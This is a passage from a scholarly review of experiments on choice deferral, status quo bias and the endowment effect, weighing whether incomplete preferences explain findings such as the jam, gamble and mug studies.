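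The failure to find a robust link does not show that people can rank everything. Experimenters cannot be sure that every participant finds a given trade-off hard, and many people may clearly prefer one of a likely $15 and an unlikely $35. Adding an option can also reduce deferral, because someone who dislikes the original option may like the new one.

Krijnen, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans (2015), in *Decision importance as a cue for deferral*, found such a reduction in two online experiments about renting an apartment. Some participants could rent one apartment at $780 a month, and others could choose between that one and a slightly better located one at $820. Both groups could instead wait to learn about other apartments. Of those with one apartment to consider, 68% waited, compared with 47% of those with two. The researchers nearly repeated the experiment with the better located apartment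 at $840, to make the choice harder. Fewer people again waited when there were two apartments, but the difference was smaller (55%, compared with 67% for one apartment). The harder trade-off may have led more people to wait, or the apartment may just have been less attractive at the higher price.

If adding a second option increases deferral, the increase is therefore hard to explain by value maximisation, but a decrease does not show that everyone could rank the two options. Some people may have deferred because they could not rank them, while a larger number chose because the second option gave them something they wanted. Comparing conflict with dominance avoids this problem if the best option under dominance is also available under conflict, as in the gamble experiment.

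The evidence for a related finding has also weakened. Dhar and Simonson proposed in 2003 that when people are allowed to choose nothing, middling options lose more support than options with one outstanding strength. This would make sense if some people pick a middling option only because they have to pick something. In a forthcoming commentary, Evangelidis reports nine preregistered replications, whose plans were fixed before the data came in. They supported only some of the original hypotheses, and allowing people to choose nothing did not systematically take support from particular options. In 2015, Gerasimou proposed a model of deferral and status quo bias intended partly to explain findings from the 2003 research. Fitting those findings is weaker evidence for the model when it is unclear how reliable they are.

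### Unattractive options and close options

The simplest reason to defer is that nothing on offer is good enough. Even a person with complete preferences may wait when every option falls below a minimum standard. Offering each option alone tests for this. In the pen experiment, 75% of students took the Zebra when it was the only prize, so most of them found it acceptable. In the apartment experiments, most people rejected the only apartment on offer, even though the instructions described it as meeting their needs at a very good price. They could not have been torn between apartments on the website, but they may have hoped for something better or been unable to rank this apartment against continuing the search.

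Dhar (1997) found that people defer more when the options are close in attractiveness. Replacing a good option with a poor one could reduce deferral. A fixed standard cannot explain this, because someone who only asks whether the best option is good enough should never become more likely to choose when the menu gets worse.

The effect of closeness shrank significantly when Dhar first let people practise trading the options off against money. This fits the account of imprecise preferences, since someone who starts with a range of values for a free hour might narrow it through practice and then be able to rank more jobs. But practice would also help someone who has a single value and is unsure what it is. The result shows that hesitation depends on how well people know their own trade-offs, but not whether they had a precise trade-off to discover.

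### The importance of the decision

Krijnen and colleagues ran seven experiments to test whether a decision's importance alone makes people defer it. All the decisions were hypothetical, and participants came from an online labour platform. Within each experiment, the researchers changed how much was at stake and kept the options the same.

| Decision | Less important version | Deferred | More important version | Deferred |
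|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retirement plan | Affects 3% of retirement income | 69% | Affects 80% | 87% |
| Retirement plan, free to switch later | Affects 3% | 65% | Affects 80% | 79% |
| Laptop | Returnable | 21% | Not returnable | 33% |
| Career course | Little effect on career | 13% | Large effect | 25% |
| One apartment | Two months | 58% | Two years | 78% |
| Two apartments, with a trade-off | Two months | 40% | Two years | 53% |
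| Two apartments, one dominant | Two months | 40% | Two years | 46% |

The one-apartment and trade-off rows come from the $820 experiment, and the near-repeat gave similar results. Every difference except the one in the last row was statistically significant.

Several of these experiments rule out ordinary reasons for waiting. People who could switch retirement plans at any time lost no flexibility by enrolling. Participants choosing a laptop had already seen all five models, so they knew what other shops might have. They also knew that the two models on offer might sell out.

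The career course experiment did the most to remove practical reasons for waiting. Participants learned that there were only three courses, that no further information existed, and that every course would start in twelve months whether they enrolled now or a month later. Half of them would also lose a $20 discount by waiting. Among those who thought the choice mattered greatly for their careers, 22% waited when it cost $20, compared with 28% when it was free. Across the whole experiment, the cost made no significant difference to how many people waited.

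Krijnen and colleagues infer that people take longer over decisions that seem important because they think important decisions ought to take time. This explanation of deferral rivals incomplete preferences because importance increased deferral even when there was only one apartment to consider. Participants also tended to rate important decisions as harder, so an experimenter who compares a difficult choice with an easy one may also make the difficult choice seem more important, and thereby increase deferral.

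The two explanations partly overlap, however. In the career course experiment, people who rated the decision as more important also wanted to be more certain which course they liked best. Someone with a vague leaning towards one course may act on it when little is at stake but wait when the decision matters more. Importance would then raise how firm a preference has to be before the person acts on it.

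In the last row of the table, fewer people deferred a two-year lease when one apartment dominated the other. People with complete preferences would also defer less in that case, because the dominant apartment, which cost $780 and was the better located of the two, was better than anything available in the experiments with a trade-off. The lower deferral rate therefore doesn't support the conflict effect.

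### Running out of time

Another explanation is that people defer because they haven't finished deciding. Bhatia and Mullett (2016), in *The dynamics of deferred decision*, start from a standard psychological model of choice in which a person gathers evidence about each option until the support for one of them reaches a threshold. They add a time limit, after which the person defers if no option has reached the threshold. It takes longer to decide between evenly matched options, so people run out of time more often. One detailed version of the model reproduces eight findings about deferral, including the effects of dominance and of closeness in value.

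Bhatia and Mullett also ran an experiment in which the same people made choices both with and without the option to defer. Decision times were related to how often people deferred, as their model predicts. A theory that specifies only which pairs a person can rank makes no prediction about decision times, so their model arguably explains more.

Dhar and Nowlis (1999), in *The effect of time pressure on consumer choice deferral*, found in five studies that time pressure reduced deferral when conflict was high but not when it was low. They argue that people in a hurry use simpler rules, which do not weigh each advantage against each disadvantage. A simple reading of the time-limit model suggests instead that hurried people should defer more, but the model could accommodate the result if pressure also lowers the threshold, so that people settle for less evidence. Giving people unlimited time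 would be more informative. Those who defer because they ran out of time should then be able to choose, whereas those with a real gap in their preferences could think for a long time and still be torn.

Gerasimou (2020), in *Decision Conflict, Choice Deferral and Power Logit*, shows how little a model needs in order to produce deferral that looks like indecision. Each option a has a single positive value, u(a), and the probability of choosing it from a menu A is

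P(a, A) = [u(a) / (sum of the values of all options in A)]^p, where p is greater than 1.

With two or more options, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability of deferring. When p is 2, it is as if the person evaluates the options twice, with some error each time, and chooses only if the same option wins both times. If two options have equal values, each has a 25% chance of winning both times, so the person defers half the time. A person with only one option always takes it.

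Suppose two options have values of 10 and 0.1. The formula gives a 2% chance of deferral. Adding an option worth 9.9 raises the chance to 51%, because the top two options are now close in value. Adding another worth 100 lowers it to 29%. Deferral can therefore rise or fall as the menu grows, even though each option has a fixed value and the values imply a complete ranking.

The small-improvement test also fails to distinguish incomparable options from noisy judgements about two nearly equal values. If two options are each worth 10 to a person and one improves to 10.1, the chance of deferral stays at 50%, to the nearest tenth of a percentage point. An observer who saw the person hesitate before and after the improvement might wrongly conclude that the options were incomparable.

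Narrow dominance is a better test. The gambles x and x′ are close in value, but x is better in the only respect in which they differ. If average winnings stand in for value, the formula with p equal to 2 predicts a deferral rate of 49.9% both for x and x′ and for x and y. Tversky and Shafir reported 40% for the first pair and 64% for the second, but this is one of the comparisons that Evangelidis and colleagues examined, and the difference is not yet dependable. A reliable difference would show that people respond to the trade-off itself and not just to how close the options are overall. It would not rule out Bhatia and Mullett's account, since their model compares options attribute by attribute and also predicts less deferral under dominance.

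### Choice overload

Choice overload concerns how many options there are. Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published the best-known example in 2000. They set up a tasting booth in an upmarket grocery store and displayed either 6 jams or 24. Shafir gives these results:

| Jams on display | Shoppers who stopped | Of those, bought jam | Buyers as a share of all shoppers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40% | 30% | 12% |
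| 24 | 60% | 3% | 1.8% |

The last column, which multiplies the other two percentages, shows that a smaller share of all passing shoppers bought jam when the larger display was out. That display might have attracted casual browsers who never meant to buy anything, which would lower the share of tasters who bought jam but would not by itself explain the lower share among all passing shoppers.

Later studies have not established a general effect of this kind. In a 2010 meta-analysis, Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd found an average effect close to zero, with wide variation between studies. In another meta-analysis in 2015, Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman accounted for the conditions under which people choose and concluded that large assortments do cause overload. These conclusions could both be right, because one would expect an average near zero if a larger choice puts people off in some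 conditions and helps them in others.

The conditions under which choice overload occurs matter more for the question of incomplete preferences than its average size. Collins's blog post *Not the jam study again* lists conditions that Scheibehenne and colleagues suggested, including complexity, time pressure and the lack of a dominant option. Collins adds that the jam study appears hard to replicate, so the conditions may be narrow. Noguchi and Hills cite recent work that links deferral more closely to difficulty in evaluating options than to their number. These factors would affect both people who cannot rank the options and people who can rank them with effort.

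Choice overload is weaker evidence of incomplete preferences than conflict between options, mainly because searching a large set takes effort. A shopper with a complete ranking of jams still has to find out which of 24 is best, and may reasonably decide that finding it isn't worth the time. Two pens take seconds to inspect, so the effort of searching can hardly explain why someone takes neither.

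Incomplete preferences can make deferral more or less likely as a menu grows, depending on the decision rule. Suppose options have random, independent scores on two attributes and a person ranks one option above another only if it scores higher on both, as the simulated traders did. Under the strict rule in Gerasimou's 2016 paper, the person defers unless one option beats all the others. With n options, the chance that one of them has the highest score on both attributes is 1 in n. In Gerasimou's 2015 model, the person defers only if they cannot rank any two of the options, which requires the order of the options on one attribute to be the exact reverse of their order on the other.

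| Options | Chance of deferral if one option must beat all the others | Chance of deferral if one option must beat at least one other |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 83% | 0.1% |
| 24 | 96% | Almost zero |

The same gaps in preference therefore produce severe overload under one rule and the opposite under the other. Evidence that large menus discourage people from choosing would count against the 2015 model, as Gerasimou recognises, but not against incomplete preferences. Evidence that large menus don't have this effect would also leave open whether preferences are incomplete.

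### Patterns that could separate the causes

A single deferral can come from indecision, low-quality options or overload, but these causes should produce different patterns of choice when the same person faces several menus. Gerasimou's 2016 paper models each cause separately. An indecisive person has incomplete preferences and uses the strict rule. A person with high standards has a complete ranking and defers unless the best option exceeds a fixed threshold. An overloaded person also has a complete ranking but defers whenever the menu is too complex, and adding options never makes a menu simpler.

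| Test | Indecision | Low quality | Overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer each option alone | Takes every option | Refuses at least one | Takes every option |
| Remove options from a menu the person deferred on | May now choose | Still defers | May now choose |
| Add an option that is clearly better than the rest | Chooses it | Chooses it if it meets the standard | Still defers |
| Offer x, y and z together to someone who chose x over y and y over z | Chooses x | Chooses x | May defer |

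Offering each option alone separates people with high standards from the rest, and adding a clearly better option then separates indecision from overload. Chernev and colleagues report in a meta-analysis that consumers are more likely to buy from an assortment when it contains a dominant option. This favours indecision over a simple limit on menu size as the explanation. Some effort-based explanations remain possible, because an obviously better product also saves shoppers from inspecting the others. Gerasimou acknowledges that a standout option may attract people even in a menu they would otherwise find too complex. A stricter test would make the best option clearly superior once people examine it, but no easier to spot.

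Even with these tests, some records of choices fit both indecision and overload. Suppose a person takes each of w, x, y and z when it is the only option, chooses w over x and y over z, and defers on every other menu. They may be unable to rank any other pair, or they may find every other menu too complex. If they instead choose w whenever it is available and defer on every menu of two or more options without it, only indecision fits, because under the overload model someone who can cope with w, x and y together should also be able to cope with x and y.

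The tests require observing one person's decisions across many menus. The pen and gamble experiments compared different groups, so they cannot show that any particular person would take either prize when it is offered alone but neither when both are offered. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues collected choices and deferrals from individuals in the laboratory and found that a model with incomplete preferences explained the combined data better than rational choice did.

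## Experiments on status quo bias

If people keep the status quo when they cannot rank two options, status quo bias should disappear when one option is clearly better and grow as the options become harder to compare. Researchers measure this bias by comparing how often people choose an option when it is the status quo with how often they choose it when there is no status quo.

### The original questionnaire

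Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students, most of them in the first year of a business degree, a series of hypothetical decisions. In one, the student had inherited a large sum. The neutral version had the student choose whether to invest it in a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, treasury bills or municipal bonds. In the status quo version, much of the inheritance was already in one of these investments, and the student could leave it there or move it at insignificant cost. Each student saw only one version of a question, and nobody received any payment.

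In 46 of 66 comparisons, students chose an option most often when it was the status quo, less often in the neutral version, and least often when something else was the status quo. Samuelson and Zeckhauser summarise the results in two equations, where N is the share of people who choose an option in the neutral version:

share choosing it as the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83N

share choosing it when another option is the status quo = 0.83N

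If half of people would choose an option in a neutral pair, about 59% therefore choose it when it is the status quo. This would happen if 17% of people kept whatever they were given and everyone else chose as they would have in the neutral version. Those 17% could be people who were unable to rank the options, but they could equally be people who were not paying attention or who thought a change was not worth the trouble.

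Samuelson and Zeckhauser also report that the bias was weaker when people had a stronger preference for an option, and relatively larger when there were more options. Both findings follow from the equations even if the same 17% of people keep the status quo every time, although incomplete preferences also seem to predict the first. When an option is already popular, fewer people would otherwise choose something else, so making it the status quo adds fewer supporters. When there are more options, each starts with fewer supporters, so the same gain is proportionally larger.

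Differences between questions are more informative. The table shows some of the choices between two options.

| Choice | As the status quo | Neutral version | Other option is the status quo |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Coast academic job over a West Coast one | 80% | 74% | 21% |
| Safety budget split 60–40 over 50–50 | 61% | 46% | 24% |
| Moderate-risk company over high-risk | 63% | 60% | 44% |
| Silver car over red | 67% | 70% | 62% |
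| Tan car over white | 40% | 56% | 52% |

The status quo strongly affected the choice of job but had almost no effect on the choice of car colour. This is roughly what one would expect if the bias came from difficulty in comparing options, since jobs differ in many ways and most people know which colours they like. But some of these percentages come from fewer than 20 students, nobody measured how hard the comparisons were, and the choice of colour did show a bias when there were four cars to choose from.

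*Revisiting the status quo bias* (Xiao, Piara and colleagues, 2021), a preregistered replication, found the same contrast with larger samples. It repeated four of the questions, each with four options, in two online experiments with just over 300 Americans in each. The bias reappeared for the safety budget, the investments and the jobs, with little or no sign of it for car colour. Xiao and colleagues suggest that people have clearer preferences about colour. They also give other possible explanations: changing the colour would cost nothing and carry little uncertainty, and the car dealer had imposed the original colour, so participants had no earlier choice of their own to defend.

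In another of the 1988 questions, students acted as a water commissioner who had to divide water between a town and its farmers during a drought. They gave the town an average of 153,000 acre-feet when the previous commissioner had given it 100,000, and an average of 200,000 when the previous allocation was 300,000. Someone who thought anything between about 150,000 and 200,000 was defensible might have moved from the previous figure only to the nearer end of that range. Anchoring, the tendency to start from a given number and adjust too little, would produce the same pattern.

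### Health plans and pensions

Samuelson and Zeckhauser also looked for status quo bias in real decisions, starting with Harvard University employees' choice of health insurance. Only about 3% of employees changed plan in a typical year. The rest may simply have liked their plans, so the researchers compared existing employees with new ones, who had no plan to keep. Among employees aged 21 to 31, 27% of those who had enrolled before 1980 were in the long-established Blue Cross plan, compared with 6% of recent enrollees. Among those aged 52 to 61, the figures were 50% and 25%.

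The one large movement between plans came when Blue Cross introduced a cheaper version of its standard plan, with higher deductibles. Within a year, 466 members of the standard plan had switched to it, about 5% of everyone enrolled. The two plans were easy to compare because they differed mainly in price and deductible, whereas the rival plans were harder to compare because they organised care differently. Incomplete preferences would explain why people made the easy comparison and avoided the hard one, but an ordinary switching cost would also explain the pattern, because members who stayed with Blue Cross could keep their doctors.

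The pension data are weaker evidence of a bias. Once a year, university staff could change how they divided new contributions between a bond fund and a share fund at no cost, but only 28% of those surveyed had ever done so. However, new and existing members of the same age mostly chose similar divisions, so Samuelson and Zeckhauser could not show that inertia had kept people away from what they would now choose. Only one in three surveyed members thought their original division had been an informed choice, one in four called it a guess, and almost half of all members split the money equally. Many members may therefore never have had a preference to act on, though better information might have given them one.

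### A status quo that narrows the options

In the model of Masatlioglu and Ok (2013), *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments*, a person without a status quo chooses the option with the highest utility. A person who already has something, x, first rules out every option that is not appealing from the standpoint of x, then chooses the remaining option with the highest utility. x itself is never ruled out. The status quo limits which options the person can choose but does not change their utilities.

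In the career example, suppose the person who values a weekly free hour at somewhere between $1,000 and $3,000 a year uses $2,500 as a working rate when they have to choose. Suppose also that a new job appeals to them only if it beats their present one at both ends of the range.

| Option | Total at $1,000 per hour | Total at $3,000 per hour | Total at the working rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law ($60,000, 10 hours) | $70,000 | $90,000 | $85,000 |
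| Music ($50,000, 15 hours) | $65,000 | $95,000 | $87,500 |
| Law with $1,000 more | $71,000 | $91,000 | $86,000 |

If the person has no job, they choose music. If they already have the first law job, music fails the test at the lower rate, so they take the better-paid law job. The status quo changes which of the two new jobs they choose, even though they don't keep their current job.

Masatlioglu and Ok show that a special case of the model amounts to status quo maintenance, with a completion added to choose among the improvements. If making an option the status quo always turns it from one possible choice into the only one, the options that are appealing from a status quo x are those that beat x on every one of a set of criteria. Masatlioglu and Ok had already described a person who first looks for options that dominate the status quo in *Rational choice with status quo bias* (2005). In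 the general model, the limits on choice could come from regret or a dislike of losses just as well as from missing preferences, so evidence for that model is not yet evidence of incompleteness.

The model's one firm prediction is that, as long as the status quo stays the same, a person's choices will be as consistent as those of someone with a complete ranking. For example, a person who would leave the status quo for some option in a small menu should not go back to it when more options are added.

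### Larger menus

*Status Quo Bias in Large and Small Choice Sets* (Dean, 2008) allows for this reversal by treating the status quo as a way to avoid a difficult decision. In Dean's conflict model, a person with incomplete preferences usually keeps the status quo unless one option is at least as good as all the others. This strict rule could explain the pen experiment. In the information overload model, people also become less able to compare the same two options as the menu grows.

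Dean tested these ideas with lotteries for real money. Participants first chose among three lotteries, two of which were so poor that almost everyone took the third. That lottery became the status quo, and they could then keep it or switch to one from a new list. In the first experiment, 35 people faced menus of 3, 12 and 20 lotteries with the same status quo. Seventeen chose consistently across the menus, and another 13 were inconsistent only in that they returned to the status quo in a larger menu. Dean calculated that random variation in choice would produce that pattern in 14% of people, compared with the 37% observed.

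Another experiment tested whether hard comparisons caused the bias. Lottery R paid $4 with an 80% chance and $20 otherwise, while lottery M paid $4 or $9 with equal chances. When these were the only options, 47% of people chose R if it was the status quo and 37% chose it if M was, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Dean then added ten lotteries, each plainly worse than R or M. With these added, all 19 people who had R as the status quo kept it, while only half of those who started with M chose R.

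The added lotteries, which hardly anyone wanted, made the menu longer but did not make R and M any harder to compare. The conflict model therefore fails to explain the growth of the bias, and information overload fits better. Mandler's rule does not predict it either, because a longer menu can only add to the options that a person definitely prefers to the status quo.

The same experiment does support one prediction of incomplete preferences. When a menu contained either R or M, along with five lotteries worse than it, people chose the best lottery on all but one occasion, whether or not it was the status quo. But loss aversion predicts this too, because someone who swaps a lottery for one that is better in every respect gives nothing up.

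Dean also found an effect that decision avoidance cannot explain. From a menu of R, M and a still riskier lottery, E, 15% of people chose E when there was no status quo, and 44% did when R was the status quo. Masatlioglu and Ok's model allows a status quo to redirect choices among the other options in this way. But it does not allow an option to become less popular by being the status quo, and the share choosing R fell from 52% to 32%, although this fall was only marginally significant. When the menu had 20 lotteries, the shift towards E disappeared.

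Dean, Kıbrıs and Masatlioglu (2016), in *Limited Attention and Status Quo Bias*, combine the two approaches. In their model, people consider only some of the options in a large menu but always notice the status quo, which also rules out some of the options they notice. This explains both the growth of the bias with menu size and the shift towards other options. The growth may have nothing to do with incomplete preferences, since a shopper who looks at only one packet of detergent may still be able to rank the others.

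### Known and unknown odds

Maltz and Romagnoli (2015) ran the most direct test of incomplete preferences in *The Effect of Ambiguity on Status Quo Bias*. They compared gambles with known odds to ambiguous gambles, whose odds are unknown. In Bewley's theory, gaps in people's preferences arise when the odds are unknown.

The 143 student participants drew chips from bags of 100. One kind of bag held 50 white and 50 black chips. The contents of the other kind depended on the last two digits of a stock index at the time of payment, so the experimenters could not have rigged it. Participants first chose between a gamble that paid $10 for a white chip and $4 for a black one and each of 15 alternatives with other prizes. They then received the $10-or-$4 gamble as their own and chose whether to switch to each of the same 15 alternatives. Status quo bias would make them choose the gamble more often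 once they owned it.

| Odds of the gamble they owned | Odds of the alternatives | Participants | Rise in the chance of choosing the owned gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Known | 33 | 4 points (not significant) |
| Known | Unknown | 43 | 12 points |
| Unknown | Known | 31 | 10 points |
| Unknown | Unknown | 36 | 1 point (not significant) |

Status quo bias appeared only when one gamble had known odds and the other did not. In those cases, the alternative had to be worth about 5% or 6% more on average to make up for not being the status quo. A dislike of unknown odds cannot explain this, because participants would have disliked them just as much before they owned anything. They also became more attached to the gamble with unknown odds when it was theirs.

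Loss aversion predicts a bias in all four rows. Suppose someone owns the $10-or-$4 gamble and can switch to one that pays $7 or $6, both with known odds. They might have preferred the safer gamble at the outset, but now they compare its prizes with the $10 they could have won and give that possible loss extra weight. Using an estimate of loss aversion from another experiment, Maltz and Romagnoli calculate that each person with two known bags should have reversed about 1.5 of their 15 choices in favour of the gamble they owned, but the actual average was 0.39.

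Bewley's model correctly predicts no bias when all the odds are known and a bias when only one gamble is ambiguous, but it fails when both gambles are ambiguous. Suppose someone thinks the chance of a white chip in an unknown bag is between 40% and 60%, and cares only about average winnings. An alternative that pays $15 or $2 from such a bag is worth between $7.20 and $9.80, so it beats a $10-or-$4 gamble with known odds, which is worth $7. If the $10-or-$4 gamble comes from a separate unknown bag, it is worth between $6.40 and $7.60, and the person can no longer rank the two. The model therefore predicts the strongest bias with two unknown bags, where Maltz and Romagnoli found almost no bias.

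Imprecise tastes do not explain the results any better. Someone unsure how much risk they can tolerate might be unable to rank a lottery paying $10 or $4 against one paying $7 or $6, even when they know the odds. If they followed status quo maintenance, they would show a bias in the first row, but there was no significant bias there or in Dean's comparison of R and M, two lotteries with known odds. So for gambles of this size, people either have a fairly definite attitude to risk or do not deal with gaps in their preferences by keeping what they have.

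Maltz and Romagnoli suggest that incompleteness may still be the cause, but that it arises when options are dissimilar in kind. On this account, people can compare two gambles with known odds, or two with unknown odds, but have trouble comparing one of each. This would also fit the behavior of the Harvard employees who moved to a similar Blue Cross plan and ignored the others. Because Maltz and Romagnoli proposed the idea after seeing their results, it needs a test in which people rate how similar the options are before anyone measures the bias. Otherwise a researcher could call any pair that shows a bias dissimilar. Masatlioglu and Ok's general model has the same weakness here, since it could have accommodated the opposite results as well.

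The pattern needs to be replicated with more people. The published tests compare each row with zero, not with the other rows. Judging by the reported averages and p-values, the two mixed treatments together differ from the two matched ones by only about two standard errors. There is also conflicting evidence from a diversification experiment in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Diversification*. Sautua (2016) found that some participants stuck with a status quo gamble under ambiguity, and notes that the major theories of ambiguity cannot accommodate this. Even so, the result with two unknown bags is a serious problem for Bewley's version of the theory, because that is the case where it was most likely to succeed.

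### Other reasons to stay put

People may also keep the status quo because switching takes time, effort or money, because they have not noticed the alternatives, because they see no reason to move, or because they value what already exists. If someone has refused to exchange what they have for something different, making them two further offers would help to show why.

| Reason for the refusal | A slightly improved version of what they have | The different option plus a few cents |
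|---|---|---|
| Incomplete preferences | Accept | Usually still refuse |
| Loss aversion | Accept | Usually still refuse |
| An exact tie | Accept | Accept |
| Switching costs | Refuse if the gain is less than the cost | Usually still refuse |
| Inattention | May not notice | May not notice |
| Value in existing things | May refuse | Usually still refuse |

Switching costs matter outside the laboratory, where a new health plan can mean a new doctor. But they explain Maltz and Romagnoli's results poorly, because switching took the same effort in all four treatments and the bias appeared in only two. Inattention is a poor explanation for the same reason, and because every participant had to answer each offer. Inattention is more plausible for Dean's longer menus. Dean suggests presenting a large menu as a series of small choices. This would also be a useful test, because the bias should shrink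 if it came from the number of options but remain if people were unable to rank the leading ones.

In *A psychological law of inertia and the illusion of loss aversion*, Gal (2006) proposes that people change their situation only when they have a motive to, and that the prospect of being equally well off is not a motive. In an experiment on an exact tie, 110 students imagined owning a quarter minted in either Denver or Philadelphia and said whether they would swap it for one from the other city if this took negligible time and effort. More than 85% chose to keep their coin. Loss aversion hardly applies here, since someone who swaps one quarter for another loses nothing.

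Incomplete preferences can't explain the result either, because the students could see that the coins were worth the same. The experiment therefore shows that people may keep the status quo when they are indifferent. It also shows that dissimilarity can't be the only cause of the bias, since two quarters are nearly identical. This result is compatible with the results for gambles if people keep what they have out of inertia when they are exactly indifferent, and if exact indifference was rare among gambles with different prizes.

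Gal agrees that exact ties between different things are rare, and attributes most status quo bias to "fuzzy" preferences, which leave people with no motive to trade. This is very close to Mandler's account, but Gal presents inertia as a fact about motivation, whereas Mandler defends it as a way to avoid harm. Observing that someone stays put cannot show which of them is right. Gal's account also has the same trouble explaining the results for two known gambles, because if preferences between them were fuzzy, inertia should have produced a bias.

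Nebel's defence of favouring what already exists could not explain a bias between gambles on coloured chips, which have no value apart from the money, but it may apply to homes, institutions and works of art. Samuelson and Zeckhauser describe a West German town that the government had to relocate to make way for a mine. Planners offered scores of layouts, and the residents chose one very similar to the old town's, with its winding streets. Samuelson and Zeckhauser think this layout was probably inefficient and treat the choice as an example of status quo bias. But the residents may have valued the town's character more than efficiency, in which case their preferences could have been complete. Nebel's argument only partly supports their choice, because the old town was going to disappear whichever plan they chose, and the new one would be a copy.

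## Experiments on the endowment effect

Researchers study the endowment effect with two basic designs. In an exchange experiment, they randomly give each participant one of two goods and offer to swap it for the other. In a pricing experiment, they give a good to half the participants, then ask the owners for a selling price and the rest for a buying price.

### Swapping a mug for chocolate

*The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves* (Knetsch, 1989) reports the best-known exchange experiment. Students in one class received a coffee mug, and students in another received a large bar of Swiss chocolate. They could then swap for the other good by holding up a paper marked "trade", and an experimenter made the exchange on the spot. Students in a third class started with neither good and chose between them.

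| Starting good | Students | Left with the mug | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 76 | 89% | 11% |
| Chocolate | 87 | 10% | 10% |
| Neither | 55 | 56% | – |

If the students had complete preferences that did not depend on ownership, about half of the owners should have swapped. Suppose 56% of students prefer the mug. Because the goods were assigned without regard to taste, about 44% of mug owners and 56% of chocolate owners would then hold the good they like less. These two shares add up to 100% whichever good is more popular, so with groups of equal size, about half of all owners should want to swap. The shares who actually swapped added up to 21%. Indifferent students had no reason to swap, but it is hard to believe that most students were exactly indifferent between a mug and a chocolate bar.

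If the two classes had similar tastes, at least 79% of students would have kept whichever good they received. Someone who cannot rank the two goods and follows status quo maintenance would do this, and so would someone who is loss averse. But if incomplete preferences were the only cause, about four in five students would have been unable to rank two cheap and familiar things. That is a lot to ask of the theory. Much of the later literature took the result as evidence of loss aversion, an inference that Plott and Zeiler (2005), in *Asymmetries in Exchange Behavior Incorrectly Interpreted as Evidence of Prospect Theory*, reject. (Prospect theory is the theory of choice from which the idea of loss aversion comes.)

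However, a swap rate of one-half would not have shown that preferences were complete, because people who cannot rank the goods and toss a coin also swap half the time. When a change of procedure makes the endowment effect disappear, people may have stopped favouring what they own but be no better able to rank the options.

### Mugs, pens and tokens

In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) set up markets in which students traded goods for money. In the first experiment, 22 of 44 students at Cornell University received mugs that sold for $6 in the university bookstore. For each price on a list, owners marked whether they would sell a mug and the others marked whether they would buy one. The experimenters calculated the price at which supply matched demand.

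*Reference Point Effects* (Dean, 2022) explains why 11 mugs should have changed hands. About half of the 22 students who like the mugs most will have received one by chance, and the other 11 should buy from the 11 owners who like the mugs least. The students also traded pens under the same rules. Before trading either good, they traded tokens. The experimenters had promised each student a fixed sum for a token, which varied between students.

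| Item | Trades predicted in each market | Trades made | Median buying price | Median selling price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 11 | 12, 11, 10 | Same as selling price | Same as buying price |
| Mugs | 11 | 4, 1, 2, 2 | $2.25–$2.75 | $5.25 |
| Pens | 11 | 4, 5, 4, 5 | $0.75 | $1.75–$2.50 |

Across this and three similar experiments, students made 91% of the predicted trades in tokens but only 31% of those in goods. Face-to-face bargaining gave a similar result. When one student in each of 35 pairs held a ticket worth $3 to its owner and $5 to the partner, 29 pairs agreed on a sale. When the same pairs bargained over a chocolate bar, seven agreed on a sale, compared with the predicted 17.5.

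The absence of a gap for tokens shows that the effort of trading did not cause the gap for mugs, since trading either took the same effort. It is also evidence against a general habit of asking high and bidding low. It does not help to choose between loss aversion and incomplete preferences, because neither predicts a gap for tokens. A student who can redeem a token for $3.75 knows that $4 is better and gives up nothing by taking it.

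Kahneman and his co-authors come close to describing incomplete preferences when they explain this difference. They write that an owner cannot simply subtract the loss of a mug from the money received, because the good and money "are not strictly commensurate". They say the resulting ambiguity about value is necessary but not sufficient for both loss aversion and the price gap. In Mandler's account, this ambiguity and status quo maintenance are together enough to produce the gap.

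### Training and the dispute over mugs

The gap might also come from misunderstanding the task. Pricing experiments often use a procedure in which an owner names the lowest acceptable price, the experimenter draws a price at random, and the owner sells if the draw is higher. Naming a price above one's minimum can only lose a good sale. People used to haggling may not see this and may ask for more than they would accept. Kahneman and colleagues ran a version with random prices and told students to answer truthfully, but the sellers' median price was still $5.75, against $2.25 for buyers. The tokens don't fully answer the objection either. Each token's value was printed on the form, so a student could give the right answer by copying it, without understanding why truthful answers are best.

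In 2005, Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler published experiments in which participants received training, anonymity and paid practice in naming prices. The gap between selling and buying prices for mugs disappeared. The practice rounds used lotteries, and Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) pointed out that the unpublished data from these rounds showed a significant and persistent gap. They ran new experiments and again found a gap for lotteries but not for mugs.

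In *Endowment Effect Theory, Subject Misconceptions and Enhancement Effect Theory*, Plott and Zeiler (2010) reply that the lottery rounds were the training, so no training came before them. They found many valuations in those rounds that made no sense, and signs that buyers and sellers held different beliefs about the same lottery. They add that they set out to test a theory about goods without risk, so mugs were the proper test. The published version of the reply, Plott and Zeiler's (2011) *The Willingness to Pay--Willingness to Accept Gap, the "Endowment Effect," Subject Misconceptions*, links the lottery gaps to unstable attitudes toward uncertainty. This is close to saying that people had no settled preference between a lottery and a sum of money.

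The finding that training eliminates the gap for mugs is in doubt. Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, tried to replicate it and found that the gap remained. Other researchers found that the gap did disappear, with and without anonymity, which suggests that any effect of the procedures comes from familiarity with the pricing task.

Of the three explanations, only misunderstanding straightforwardly predicts that training will remove the gap. Loss aversion predicts that a trained owner will still dislike giving up the mug. Incomplete preferences allow either result. A person who cannot rank a mug against any sum between $3 and $7 still has to write down one number, and training that stresses stating one's true value may lead them to settle on one figure, such as $5, for both buying and selling. The gap would then close even though the person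 remained uncertain. The theory is therefore not refuted if the gap closes, but it also gains little support if the gap survives.

### Trading experience

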